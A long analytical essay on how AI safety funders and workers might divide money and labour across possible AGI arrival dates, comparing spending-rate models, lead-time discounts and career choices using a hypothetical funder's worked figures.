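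In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He sees far more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but says the full portfolio is hard to know. The invented 60/30/10 division is consistent with his suspicion but isn't evidence for it. Because Coefficient Giving supplies over half the money, rating just its largest grants by their usefulness in each period could replace much of the guesswork.

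New donors could soon make any such estimate obsolete. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance in the next several years. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than the hypothetical funder's entire budget of $100 million.

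### Two possible dates and a fixed workforce

Working time is harder to divide than money, because nobody can save up ten years of labour and use it all at once. One argument from 2023 is that a field should therefore prepare only for the earlier arrival date at first, even if a later one is equally likely.

The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of 100 people preparing for 2029 and 2032. Here 500 people work on AI safety, and AGI will arrive in exactly 10 or exactly 20 years, with a 50% chance of each. If all 500 spend the first decade preparing for the earlier date and the second preparing for the later one, each date gets 5,000 person-years of work.

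The allocation rule also gives equal totals here because both dates have the same weight, though equal totals are not valuable in themselves. The argument only just holds, because at the end of the first decade an extra hour spent on either date would be worth the same. Any further reason to favour the later date would therefore justify starting on it sooner.

| Situation | Share of the first decade's work for the earlier date |
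|---|---|
| Equal odds of 10 and 20 years | 100% |
| The later date has a 60% chance | 80% |
| The later date has a 60% chance, and the workforce doubles after ten years | 100% |
| Equal odds of 10 and 13 years | 65% |

If the two possible arrival dates are 10 and 13 years away, the last three years are too short for preparation for the later date to catch up with preparation for the earlier one. The field has 6,500 person-years in total, so it should devote 3,250 to each date.

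The argument assumes that a person-year in the second decade can replace one in the first. This is false for many projects with long lead times, even when the dates are ten years apart. An international inspection system may need years of negotiation before inspections begin, and a student recruited in year 12 will not be running a research group by year 20. MacAskill and Taylor make the general point in their Forethought note that some work for long timelines cannot be postponed without loss.

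Suppose half the value of preparing for the later date comes from slow work that people must do in the first decade. The other half can wait, because there will be plenty of labour for it in the second decade. The slow work then has a weight of 25%, compared with 50% for the earlier date, so about 333 of the 500 people should spend the first decade preparing for the earlier date and 167 should do the slow work.

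The argument also applies less well to funders. A donor can spend $50 million preparing for the earlier date and keep $50 million for the later one, though how fast to spend is a separate question.

### Which work suits which period

Dividing money between periods is only useful if a funder knows which projects belong to each. A reader of Delaney's post on which timelines to act on suggested a table that rates each intervention high, medium or low for each period. The policy and field-building rows below follow Delaney's broad classification, and the finer ratings are rough judgements.

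| Work | By the end of 2029 | 2030–2036 | After 2036 | What carries over to later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inside AI companies | High | Medium | Low | Rules and habits, if the same companies still lead |
| US government policy | Medium to high | High | Medium to high | Laws and expert staff, unless a later government removes them |
| Chinese and middle-power policy | Low | Medium to high | High | Contacts and trust, which grow with time |
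| Technical research on current models | High | Medium | Low to medium | Trained researchers, and any methods that still work on new kinds of AI |
| Field-building among students | Low | Medium to high | High | Nearly everything, since graduates go on to teach others |

**Policy inside AI companies** is most useful if AGI arrives early, because a few companies now lead the field and persuading one of them can change how a large part of frontier AI is developed. MacAskill and Taylor think other companies or a government project may have overtaken them by 2035. A company can also change its rules much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

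Delaney thinks US policy matters on nearly all timelines. New laws in particular may come too late if AGI arrives early, because governments are slow and usually act only after the public has begun to care, which may take longer than three years. But an official who already has the power to demand safety tests can use it within months, so a funder preparing for early arrival should favour advisers to such officials over campaigns for legislation.

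**Chinese and middle-power policy** becomes more valuable the later AGI arrives. (Middle powers are countries such as Britain and Canada that have some influence over AI but do not lead it.) American companies will probably build AGI if it arrives soon, while MacAskill and Taylor consider China and the United States about equally likely to lead in 2045. Money alone may not be enough to expand this work. Manifund reports that Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety in Europe and Asia, including China, plans to provide about $100 million in 2026. Yet *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post about Coefficient Giving's funding, still lists policy work in neglected countries as a major gap and attributes it to a shortage of promising applications. If the invented funder cannot find good projects for its $94 million, it cannot follow the allocation rule.

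How soon field-building helps depends on whom it recruits. A high-school programme does little before 2030, but an experienced machine-learning researcher who moves into AI safety can contribute within a year. The funder should rate grants for these two kinds of recruitment separately.

Some lasting effects of preparing for early AGI are harmful. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to avoid statements that would discredit them if AGI took a long time to arrive. Cotton-Barratt similarly argued in 2015 that if a large effort on early arrival gave the impression of certainty and AGI did not come, people might pay less attention to later warnings. Campaigns that present AI safety as a way to beat China could also make it harder to work with Chinese researchers later.

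#### When carry-over changes the answer

The funder's figures of $6 million and $94 million rest on the assumption that work aimed at one period does nothing for the others. If a quarter of the work aimed at earlier periods remains useful in later ones, other people's spending already gives later arrival the equivalent of $90 million + 0.25 × ($540 million + $270 million) = $292.5 million, so that period is much less neglected than it looked. A dollar the funder spends on early arrival would also help in the two later periods.

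Together, these two effects reverse the recommendation, so the funder should put all $100 million into early arrival. If only 10% of early work's value carries over, the best division is $51 million for 2030–2036 and $49 million for later. In its earlier comparison of early and late work, the funder assumed that half of this value carried over to 2030–2036, which favours early arrival even more strongly.

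The funder can therefore estimate how useful each grant would be in each of the three periods, multiply each estimate by the value of the next dollar in that period, and add the results. It should not begin by assigning each grant to a single period. If a quarter of earlier work carries over, the next dollar is worth 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2 in the three periods, in arbitrary units. A US policy grant that is 80% as useful as specialised work in every period is worth 0.8 × (1.1 + 1.3 + 1.2), or about 2.9. A specialised early grant is worth about 1.7 if a quarter of its value carries over to each later period.

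### Planning to one percentile

Few people will do this arithmetic for every decision, so several writers have suggested choosing a single date from the distribution and planning for it.

*AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 forum post, argues for planning around the date by which AGI is 10% likely, rather than the median date. Because everyone's life is at stake, the post argues, people should finish preparing before the danger becomes substantial, and planning around the median would leave a 50% chance of being too late. It also argues that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10 to 15 years, humanity would do far more to prepare than it now does for AI.

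The comparison is a good reason to spend more on AI safety in total. It is much less useful for deciding how to divide the money, because a 10% chance of early arrival leaves a 90% chance that AGI comes later or not at all. According to the post, the probability of disaster if AGI arrives in that year matters as well as the date. In the comments, one reader challenged the post's claim of a growing consensus on a 10% chance within ten years. A researcher replied with figures from a 2019 survey, in which the estimated chance was around 8% by 2032.

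Applying the 10% rule every year also keeps a planner from starting long projects. The hypothetical funder's 10th percentile is now the end of 2027, one year away. If AGI has not arrived by then, the new 10th percentile will be about 11 months away, and after another year without AGI it will be less than 10 months away. A January 2026 restatement of the argument put the 10% date in 2026. A planner who followed the rule strictly would never start a five-year project, however valuable, and might spend a decade on one-year projects.

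If the hypothetical funder plans around the 30th percentile, as Delaney suggests, it can support projects of up to three years. Planning around the median would allow longer projects, but there is a 50% chance that AGI would arrive before that date. Delaney calls the 30th-percentile suggestion very simplistic and agrees that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

For dividing money, the 10th and 30th percentiles both direct everything to arrival by the end of 2029, and the median directs everything to 2030–2036. How well each shortcut does depends on other people's spending. The table gives the good done by the funder's $100 million as a percentage of the most it could do, leaving carry-over aside:

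| How the funder divides its $100 million | Others spend $540, $270 and $90 million | Others spend $300 million on each period |
|---|---|---|
| All on early arrival (10th or 30th percentile) | 39% | 98% |
| All on 2030–2036 (median) | 63% | 86% |
| All on later arrival | almost 100% | 57% |
| By its own probabilities (30/35/35) | 81% | 87% |

Delaney's shortcut works very well if everyone else has spread their money evenly, but poorly if they have already concentrated it on early arrival. A funder that doesn't know which they have done can divide its money in proportion to its own probabilities and lose at most 19% in these two cases. If it expects a large part of early work to carry over, it should move more of the money to early arrival.

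### Why a community should spread and its members specialise

Ord wants funders, career advisers and movement builders to think about the whole community's portfolio, which should cover the full range of credible dates. Individuals do not each need to spend 30% of their week on early arrival and 35% on each of the later periods.

One reason is that a small contribution barely changes the total for any period, so returns hardly diminish over the amount a single person or small funder can add. Suppose others spend $540 million on the earliest period, $270 million on the middle one and $90 million on the latest, and nothing carries over between periods. A funder with less than $90 million should then give all of it to the latest period. A funder with between $90 million and about $430 million should divide its money between the two later periods, and a funder with more than that should also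 give some to the earliest.

People also differ in what they do well. Suppose that in a year an official who oversees AI companies can do either 10 units of work useful if AGI arrives early or 4 units useful if it arrives late, while a student can do 1 or 6. If both split their time evenly, they produce 5.5 units for early arrival and 5 for late. If each specialises, they produce more of both, 10 and 6. Delaney therefore suggests that people in frontier AI companies and key government posts concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all assign the same probabilities to arrival dates.

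A single date is also easier for one person or a small organisation to work with. A team can ask what it must finish by the end of 2029, but if it plans for every possible date, it may give each one too little attention. Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team is an example of this approach within a larger organisation.

Specialisation works badly if every funder chooses the same gap. Suppose two funders with $100 million each see the same figures for others' spending, and neither knows about the other. Each gives $6 million to work aimed at AGI arriving in 2030–2036 and $94 million to work aimed at later arrival. Together they spend $12 million and $188 million, when the best division of their $200 million would have been $66 million and $134 million. They could avoid most of that mistake by telling each other, before making grants, how much they intend to spend on each period.

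## How fast funders should spend

Funders who have chosen which AGI arrival dates to prepare for still have to decide when to spend their money. Money spent in 2027 can pay for work aimed at the 2040s, such as training students. Saving that money would let it grow, but it may be worth little for safety if AGI arrives before they spend it.

The hypothetical funder can work out what return would make up for that risk. It sees a 10% chance of AGI in 2027. If money does the same good whenever the funder spends it before AGI, and none afterwards, a dollar saved until the start of 2028 has to grow to $1.11 (1/0.90) to break even. The funder needs a return of 12.5% for 2028, 14% for 2029 and 8% for 2030. American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century, so on this simple test the funder should not save before 2030.

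### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell gives the general argument for saving in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Money that earns 7% a year roughly doubles every decade. The cost of doing good rises too, but Trammell expects it to rise more slowly, because interest rates include a reward for waiting that a patient person does not need.

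Suppose making someone better off becomes 4% more expensive each year because people are getting richer, and people care 2% less about their own wellbeing for each year they have to wait for it. They will then save only if they earn about 6% a year. A philanthropist who cares equally about people in every year earns the same 6% but needs only 4% to keep up with costs, so they can do about 2% more good for each year they wait.

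Trammell gives two other reasons for waiting. First, later donors will know more. Nobody could have given away anti-malarial bed nets two hundred years ago, before anyone knew about germs. Second, now is probably not the time when money can do the most good. Founders Pledge, an organisation of entrepreneurs who promise to give to charity, acted on this reasoning by starting the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million (*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). Inside Philanthropy (2021) quotes Trammell as saying the fund will do most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding".

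A war could destroy a fund that saves its money for later, its trustees could abandon its aims, or humanity could die out before they spend anything. Trammell advises funders to wait for a pivotal moment, but someone who expects AGI within ten years thinks that moment has nearly come. Some grants are also investments. If a grant trains researchers who go on to train others, the field's capacity may grow faster than the money would have grown in shares.

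The best pace also depends on other funders. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models funders who differ in patience and pay for the same public good. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders do all the early spending and the patient ones take over later. Expecting AGI soon affects a funder much as impatience does, so funders with long timelines may reasonably save while others spend. Cook suggests in *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* that "patient" should mean thinking the community spends too fast. Under that definition, a patient funder could still give away a fifth of their capital every year.

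### How the Cook and Corlouer model works

Cook and Corlouer include the threat of AGI directly in their calculation. They imagine a single funder that controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well.

1. Unspent money grows, at first by 20% a year, about as fast as effective altruism's funds had been growing, and eventually by 8.5%.
2. Spending on research adds to a stock of knowledge and trained researchers. Each year's addition is proportional to spending to the power of 0.3, so twice the money adds only 1.23 times as much. About 3% of the stock goes out of date each year.
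3. Other spending buys influence over how companies develop AI, through anything from personal contacts to laws. Here the power is 0.2, so twice the money adds 1.15 times as much. Influence fades quickly, losing half its value in 2.8 years, and competition eventually makes it 50 times as expensive as in 2015.
4. Research (*R*) and influence (*I*) combine into preparedness, *S* = (*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*). The weight *γ* sets how much research matters, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at very low values the scarcer one limits the result. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3.
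5. If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))). This is an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% at *S*₀ and is steeper when *l* is larger.
6. The model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results. It also discounts later dates by 2% a year, because another catastrophe might come first.

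A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. The table gives the average share of capital that the best schedule spends each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022) | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

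About half of the spending goes to research and half to influence. The figures are approximate, and those for the hard problem with late medians vary slightly within the post. At medium difficulty with a 2030 median, the best schedule does 39% better than spending 4% a year forever. For the hard problem with a 2050 median, it does less than 2% better, because the best rate is close to 4%.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". A later version drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges. On average across these draws, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

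A constant spending rate has to be low partly because it must leave money in case AGI arrives late. A funder that spent 30% a year while its savings grew by 8.5% would have less than half a percent of its original money left after 20 years. The 30% rate is therefore for the next few years, assuming an early median estimate for AGI, and a funder should lower it if those years pass without AGI.

### Why difficulty can push spending either way

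A harder problem raises the best spending rate from 25% to 35% when the median AGI forecast is 2030, but lowers it from 18% to 8% when the median is 2040. The S-shaped curve can produce this pattern. Near the bottom of the curve, a little work achieves almost nothing and a lot achieves much more, so concentrating spending in one period works better. Near the top, each further unit of work adds less, so it is better to spread the money out.

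Suppose a funder can buy 4 units of work now or, because savings grow, 5 units later. The work loses its effect quickly, as influence does in the model, so work bought now helps only if AGI arrives soon. On the hard problem, the chance of success is 0.7% with no work, 27% with 4 units and 50% with 5. On the easy problem, it is 50% with no work, 98% with 4 units and over 99% with 5.

| Best share to spend now | Early arrival 70% likely | Early arrival 30% likely |
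|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 100% | 0% |
| Easy problem | 64% | 41% |

If early arrival is 70% likely, spending everything now on the hard problem gives a 19% chance of success (0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 0.7%). Splitting the money evenly gives only 6%, because neither half is large enough to raise the chance of success much on its own.

The starting budget matters for the same reason. Cook and Corlouer's funder spends at a much higher rate when it has ten times as much money, since it can reach the steep part of the curve at once. With a tenth of the money, it saves to get there later. If the funder could not afford to get there this century, Cook and Corlouer recommend a steadier rate.

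### Keeping money for a clear warning

A funder might prefer to hold money back until there is a clear warning that AGI is close. Cook and Corlouer call this warning a "fire alarm", and their model assumes that the funder then knows exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder can spend 10% of its money in the six months after the alarm, the model's measure of success is 36% higher than with no alarm. If it can spend 20% over a year, the measure is 56% higher.

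Surprisingly, the prospect of an alarm raises spending beforehand in the model. Two inputs probably explain this. First, research after the alarm grows with spending to the power of only 0.05, so doubling the money produces less than 4% more research, and a small reserve is nearly as effective as a large one. Second, doubling the amount of existing research makes late spending 1.23 times as productive.

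The size of these gains is unreliable. Cook later accepted Trammell's objection that this part of the model is "subtly problematic", but had not recalculated the results. One problem is that the results depend on the unit of money. For example, if spending of $100 million is raised to the power of 0.3 for ordinary research and 0.05 for spending after the alarm, ordinary spending looks about 3 times as productive when measured in millions of dollars, but 100 times as productive when measured in dollars. The spending rates in the earlier table assume no alarm, so they avoid this problem.

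A warning that everyone recognises also seems unlikely. METR's report on Anthropic is about as close to an alarm as funders have had, and forecasters who read it disagreed about whether superintelligence could come in 2027. Cook and Corlouer guess that a real alarm would last about six months, with a range from one month to two years. They base this on how far a less careful company might lag behind a leader that was holding back a finished AGI. Six months is barely enough to review an application and hire a team, although an existing team could use extra money sooner. By then, companies might also let fewer outsiders in, and AI might be doing most of the research.

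### What money is worth after AGI

Michael Dickens finds much lower spending rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest, but nobody knows how much research is enough. If the funder hasn't paid for enough when AGI arrives, everyone dies and the outcome is worth nothing. Otherwise, the outcome is worth the logarithm of the money the funder has left.

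If the median AGI estimate is ten years away, the best spending rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. If the median is around 2050, the best rate peaks at 3%. If the median is a century away, the best rate is zero for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

The most important difference between the models is the value they give to leftover money. Cook and Corlouer give it none. Dickens's earlier draft also gave it none, and produced much higher spending each decade, in some cases the whole budget at once. Dickens later added a value for leftover money because a funder with nothing else to buy will obviously spend a lot on safety.

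The logarithm makes this model's results depend on the unit of money too. Suppose a funder with $100 million could spend half of it on work that raises the chance of survival from 50%. The spending is worthwhile only if the chance rises to at least 59% when money is counted in millions of dollars, but 52% is enough when it is counted in dollars. Extinction scores zero, which is also the logarithm of 1, so the model rates it no worse than surviving with a single unit of money left. A funder that mainly wants humanity to survive should reject that comparison and spend faster than Dickens's model implies. In a February 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Cook also guessed that capital would probably not be useful after AGI and favoured "more aggressive donating".

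In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money while AI is rapidly improving itself, rather than treat AGI as a deadline. MacAskill thinks money could be extremely useful then. Both think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that AI workers would spare organisations the hiring and training that make it so hard to grow today.

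They see weaknesses in their own argument for waiting. New donors might crowd out old ones, and a donor's values might change during the wait. MacAskill also worries that giving well at scale may require learning from real projects one after another, which AI labour could not speed up. They consider the argument much weaker for small donors.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply published by Manifund, Carol N (2026) says that a draft by MacAskill suggests a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund prefers 30–50%. Ignoring growth, these figures are about 1.5% and 10–18% of the remaining budget per year, counting from August 2026, when the reply appeared.

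Manifund's main objection is that other donors' money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all funding. If that donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, and $100 billion a year from other holders of AI shares also grows tenfold, the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total. With logarithmic returns, it would do about a seventieth as much good as giving the $1 billion now. The $100 billion a year seems far too high, since the Anthropic founders' entire pledge is worth $112 billion. But even with a tenth of that amount, the delayed gift would do only about a seventh as much good.

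The disagreement is also about what the money is for. Mowshowitz, quoted in the forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, expects that by then either humanity will have lost, or funding will be abundant and the best opportunities will be gone. A commenter there replies that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, so money might still improve them a great deal. Funders who want to improve those futures have a better reason to save than funders who want to prevent an AI takeover.

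### What has changed since 2022

Timelines have shortened since Cook and Corlouer took their 2040 median from Metaculus, when it was 18 years away. By February 2026, the Metaculus median was 2033, about seven years away. The closest column in their table is now the column for 2030, which was then eight years away. Someone who still accepts their other inputs should therefore start from spending 25–35% a year instead of 8–18%.

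The available funding has changed even more. Cook and Corlouer assumed a starting fund of $4 billion, based partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX failed the following month. Far more money could now reach AI safety, and most of it will come from new donors. The model's capital, however, grows only in proportion to what funders already have. *We need unhobbled donors* expects the new money to arrive slowly and unevenly, and urges existing donors to give quickly to neglected projects before it does. Cook and Corlouer tried adding new donors to their model and doubted that this would change their advice much. But they were advising a single funder who controls all the spending, and a small funder gains more from acting before the new donors arrive.

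Finding enough good grants may be harder than finding the money. Cook and Corlouer thought in 2022 that a shortage of people to vet grants was holding spending back, and Coefficient Giving was still recruiting grantmakers for that reason in 2026. Early grants can help by creating organisations that can use much larger sums later. Manifund makes the same argument and adds that new groups need time to find out what works and to earn trust.

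Funders can also buy AI labour, which gives them a reason to wait if it keeps getting cheaper and better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to start early. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research during an 18-month takeoff. Safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained early protects more of the period. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially near the start, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These percentages depend on assumed risks, and a philanthropist cannot redirect a company's computers. But a donor who waits for AI labour to improve would miss the same early benefit.

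### The pace funders have announced

In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised to give away $1 billion over the following year and to expand its capacity to make grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion…*). crypto.news describes this as the first part of a $25 billion pledge, so the Foundation would give away 4% of the total in the first year.

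That is slow compared with most of Cook and Corlouer's results, but the OpenAI Foundation gave only $7.6 million in 2024, so its giving would grow more than a hundredfold. Of the money, $100 million goes to Alzheimer's research rather than AI safety. The foundation has appointed Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to lead its work on AI resilience and is hiring a team to work "at scale".

Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but converting them into a spending rate requires knowing how much its donors intend to give to AI safety in total.

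### When the hypothetical funder should spend

The hypothetical funder compares spending a dollar at the start of 2027, 2030 or 2037. It uses its earlier leverage figures of 2 if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, 1 if it arrives in 2030–2036 and 0.5 if it arrives later. It assumes that work keeps half its value from one period to the next and that savings earn 7% a year. For simplicity, it ignores how unevenly other funders divide their money.

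A dollar spent in 2027 is worth 0.30 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.82. A dollar saved until 2030 grows to $1.23 and is worth 1.23 × (0.35 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.5) = 0.54. A dollar saved until 2037 grows to $1.97 and is worth 1.97 × 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.34.

The first row below gives these results, and each other row uses different assumptions. In the second and third rows, the funder can still spend its savings if AGI arrives before the planned date, but less effectively.

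| Assumption | Spend in 2027 | Spend in 2030 | Spend in 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are useless once AGI arrives | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Last-minute spending is a quarter as effective | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Last-minute spending is half as effective | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Savings grow tenfold by 2030, but other donors' money does not | 0.82 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All donors' money grows tenfold by 2030 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

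Waiting is better if last-minute spending is at least about 40% as effective as ordinary spending. The funder estimates a 60% chance of recognising the warning in time and an 80% chance of then getting the money to a team that can use it, and it expects such grants to do half as much good as usual. Last-minute spending would therefore be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% as effective, so the funder should spend early. The tenfold return would reverse this only if the funder earned it and other donors did not, which seems unlikely because so many of them hold shares in AI companies.

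Delaying a grant from the start of 2027 to the start of 2028 reduces its value from 0.82 to 0.66. The grant loses its 10% chance of helping with AGI arrival in 2027, worth 0.20, while the remaining 0.62 grows by 7%. The funder should therefore pass over a grant this year only if it expects to find one at least 24% better next year.

The calculation treats every grant as equally good, so it implies that the funder should spend all $100 million at once. In practice, the best applications arrive over several years and the funder's staff can vet only so many at a time, so the funder plans to spend 30% of its remaining capital each year. This is the rate in Cook and Corlouer's table for medium difficulty and a 2030 median. If savings earn 7% a year, the funder will spend about $30 million in 2027, $22 million in 2028 and $17 million in 2029, and have $42 million left at the start of 2030. If more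 good applications arrive in 2027 than $30 million can cover, it should spend more than planned unless it expects grants in 2028 to be at least 24% better.

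## Choosing projects and careers with different lead times

Lead time is the time between starting a piece of work and its having an effect. A grant paid in 2027 can still come too late if it funds a book that nobody will read until 2032. The hypothetical funder allowed for this when it compared its quick and slow grants, by multiplying each grant's value by the survival probability at the date it would finish. The table extends that calculation to longer lead times:

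| Project takes effect at the end of | Share of value it keeps | How good it must be, compared with a project that takes effect at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | Equally good |
| 2029 | 70% | 1.3 times as good |
| 2031 | 60% | 1.5 times as good |
| 2036 | 35% | 2.6 times as good |
| 2046 | 28% | 3.2 times as good |

Most of the loss in value comes in the first ten years. Stretching a ten-year project to twenty years reduces its remaining value by only a fifth, because the funder expects AGI to take decades more if it has not arrived by 2036.

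Ord's five-year book project keeps 80% of its value on his distribution and 60% on the funder's, so to match a project that takes effect immediately, it has to be 1.25 or about 1.7 times as good, respectively. In the Forethought essay, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times as good as their second best. An option that good would usually remain the best under the funder's steeper discount too.

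Ord supports this with examples of his own long projects. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. These examples show how much long projects can achieve, but not how often they succeed, because Ord picked them after they had worked.

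### Refining the discount

The simple calculation assumes that a project delivers all its value on one day. A training programme that delivers a fifth of its value at the end of each year from 2027 to 2031 keeps 73% of that value, the average of the five survival probabilities, instead of 60%.

A funder may also be able to stop a project early. Suppose a project that takes effect at the end of 2031 costs $1 million, in five equal payments at the start of each year. If the funder stops paying when AGI arrives, it expects to spend $200,000 × (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.65) = $810,000. The project then keeps 74% of its value per dollar spent (60/81). This assumes that the unspent $190,000 is fully useful after AGI arrives. If that money is only 24% as effective as usual, as the funder estimated, the figure falls to 63%. The option to stop is worth much more if the funder can also use it before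 AGI arrives, when the project is failing or a warning has come.

Some work still matters after AGI. If a project takes effect at the end of 2031, and keeps half its value in the 40% of cases where AGI arrives first, its expected value is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 80% of its full value. It then needs to be only 1.1 times as good as a project that finishes in 2027 and is useless after AGI. If the quicker project also keeps half its value, the slower one must be 1.2 times as good.

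### When labour is worth most

Discounting for lead time does not show whether the same hour of work would do more good now or later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems less clearly, so early research is more likely to address the wrong risk, use the wrong approach or duplicate what others would have done anyway.

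Ord also gave four reasons to start early. Course setting, or finding a better direction for a field, prevents more wasted work the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as training, brings benefits for longer when done early. Growth multiplies labour, and Ord thought one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours. Some work also has serial depth, meaning its stages must happen in order, as builders cannot start a skyscraper's second storey before the first. Ord was least certain about this last reason, since the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

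Ord concluded that specific research in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He recommended concentrating on growth, direction and self-improvement for the next decade and leaving more of the specialist research for later decades. The best career advice might likewise shift from movement building to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to technical work.

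This timetable assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Growth needs that long to produce such large gains. If a movement grows by 20% a year because recruits bring in others, an hour of recruiting becomes 3.6 hours over the seven years to the funder's median date, ten hours after almost 13 years, and 237 hours after 30 years.

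Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait now that researchers can study systems that may resemble the first AGI. Serial depth has become a stronger reason to start early. Work with three stages of two years each has to start by the beginning of 2027 to finish by the end of 2032. The funder sees a 55% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. Ord's recommendation to put off specialist research no longer applies even on his own schedule, because its first decade ended in 2024.

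In 2014, some readers doubted that growth and research could be separated so neatly. One commented that a movement needs interesting research to attract researchers, and that people learn things from doing concrete work that they wouldn't learn from planning it. Ord had allowed for some early research on similar grounds. When the forum featured the essay again in January 2026, it asked readers whether the field should have put more into community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One reader leaned towards yes, saying the field still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems.

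### Research that AI could finish

Some research could not be put to practical use for decades if only people worked on it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that it can still be worth doing when AGI is close, because AI systems could continue it. Even a very incomplete research agenda would help people direct those systems and rely less on the AI's judgement about which questions matter. Nesov has in mind subjects such as agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions.

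The value of such work then depends on how much of it an AI would preserve. The readers who commented on Nesov's post disagreed about several conditions:

- **Someone has to assign the work.** One reader expects the leaders of AI companies to decide what their AI researchers study, so an unfashionable agenda would get nothing. Another replies that outsiders can simply use publicly available models. That works only if companies keep selling access to their best models and do not reserve most of their computing power for themselves.
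- **People have to be able to trust the result.** An AI that completes research on AI safety may itself be unsafe, which is the problem the research was supposed to solve.
- **The early work has to point in the right direction.** A flawed agenda could lead the AI to repeat its authors' mistakes.

The head start also has to matter. An AI that can do decades of research in months might reproduce today's partial results in days.

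Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone assigns the work, a 50% chance that people can trust or check the result, and that the human head start accounts for 40% of the finished work's value. If AGI arrives first, the research then keeps 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10% of its value. One sceptical reader's guess was similar, that short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. For an agenda that people would finish at the end of 2046, the results are:

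| Share of value kept if AGI arrives first | Total value kept | How good it must be, compared with work that takes effect at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 3.2 times as good |
| 10% | 35% | 2.6 times as good |
| 50% | 64% | 1.4 times as good |

Nesov's argument therefore justifies a smaller discount, but the title is too strong unless AI would preserve nearly all the value. The same sceptic points out that distant theory also takes time away from work on the safety of current systems.

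The argument has clearer consequences for *how* to do such research. If AI may finish the work, a researcher should first state the problem precisely and find ways to check proposed answers, and leave engineering until AI makes it easy. Collecting data on slow processes also remains valuable. One reader gives the example of ageing research, where scientists must follow people for years and better analysis cannot shorten the study.

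### A student choosing between a doctorate and a job

Career capital means the skills, credentials, connections and reputation that let someone do more good later. A doctorate builds career capital, but it can take six years. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, an adviser at 80,000 Hours uses a Metaculus forecast from around January 2023 to estimate how much value a six-year delay would lose. The forecast gave a 9% chance that AI had already met the question's conditions and a 41% chance that it would first meet them after January 2029. If work done after AI meets the conditions is useless, a delayed career keeps 41/91 = 45% of its value. The delay is then worthwhile if the doctorate makes the student a little more than twice as effective.

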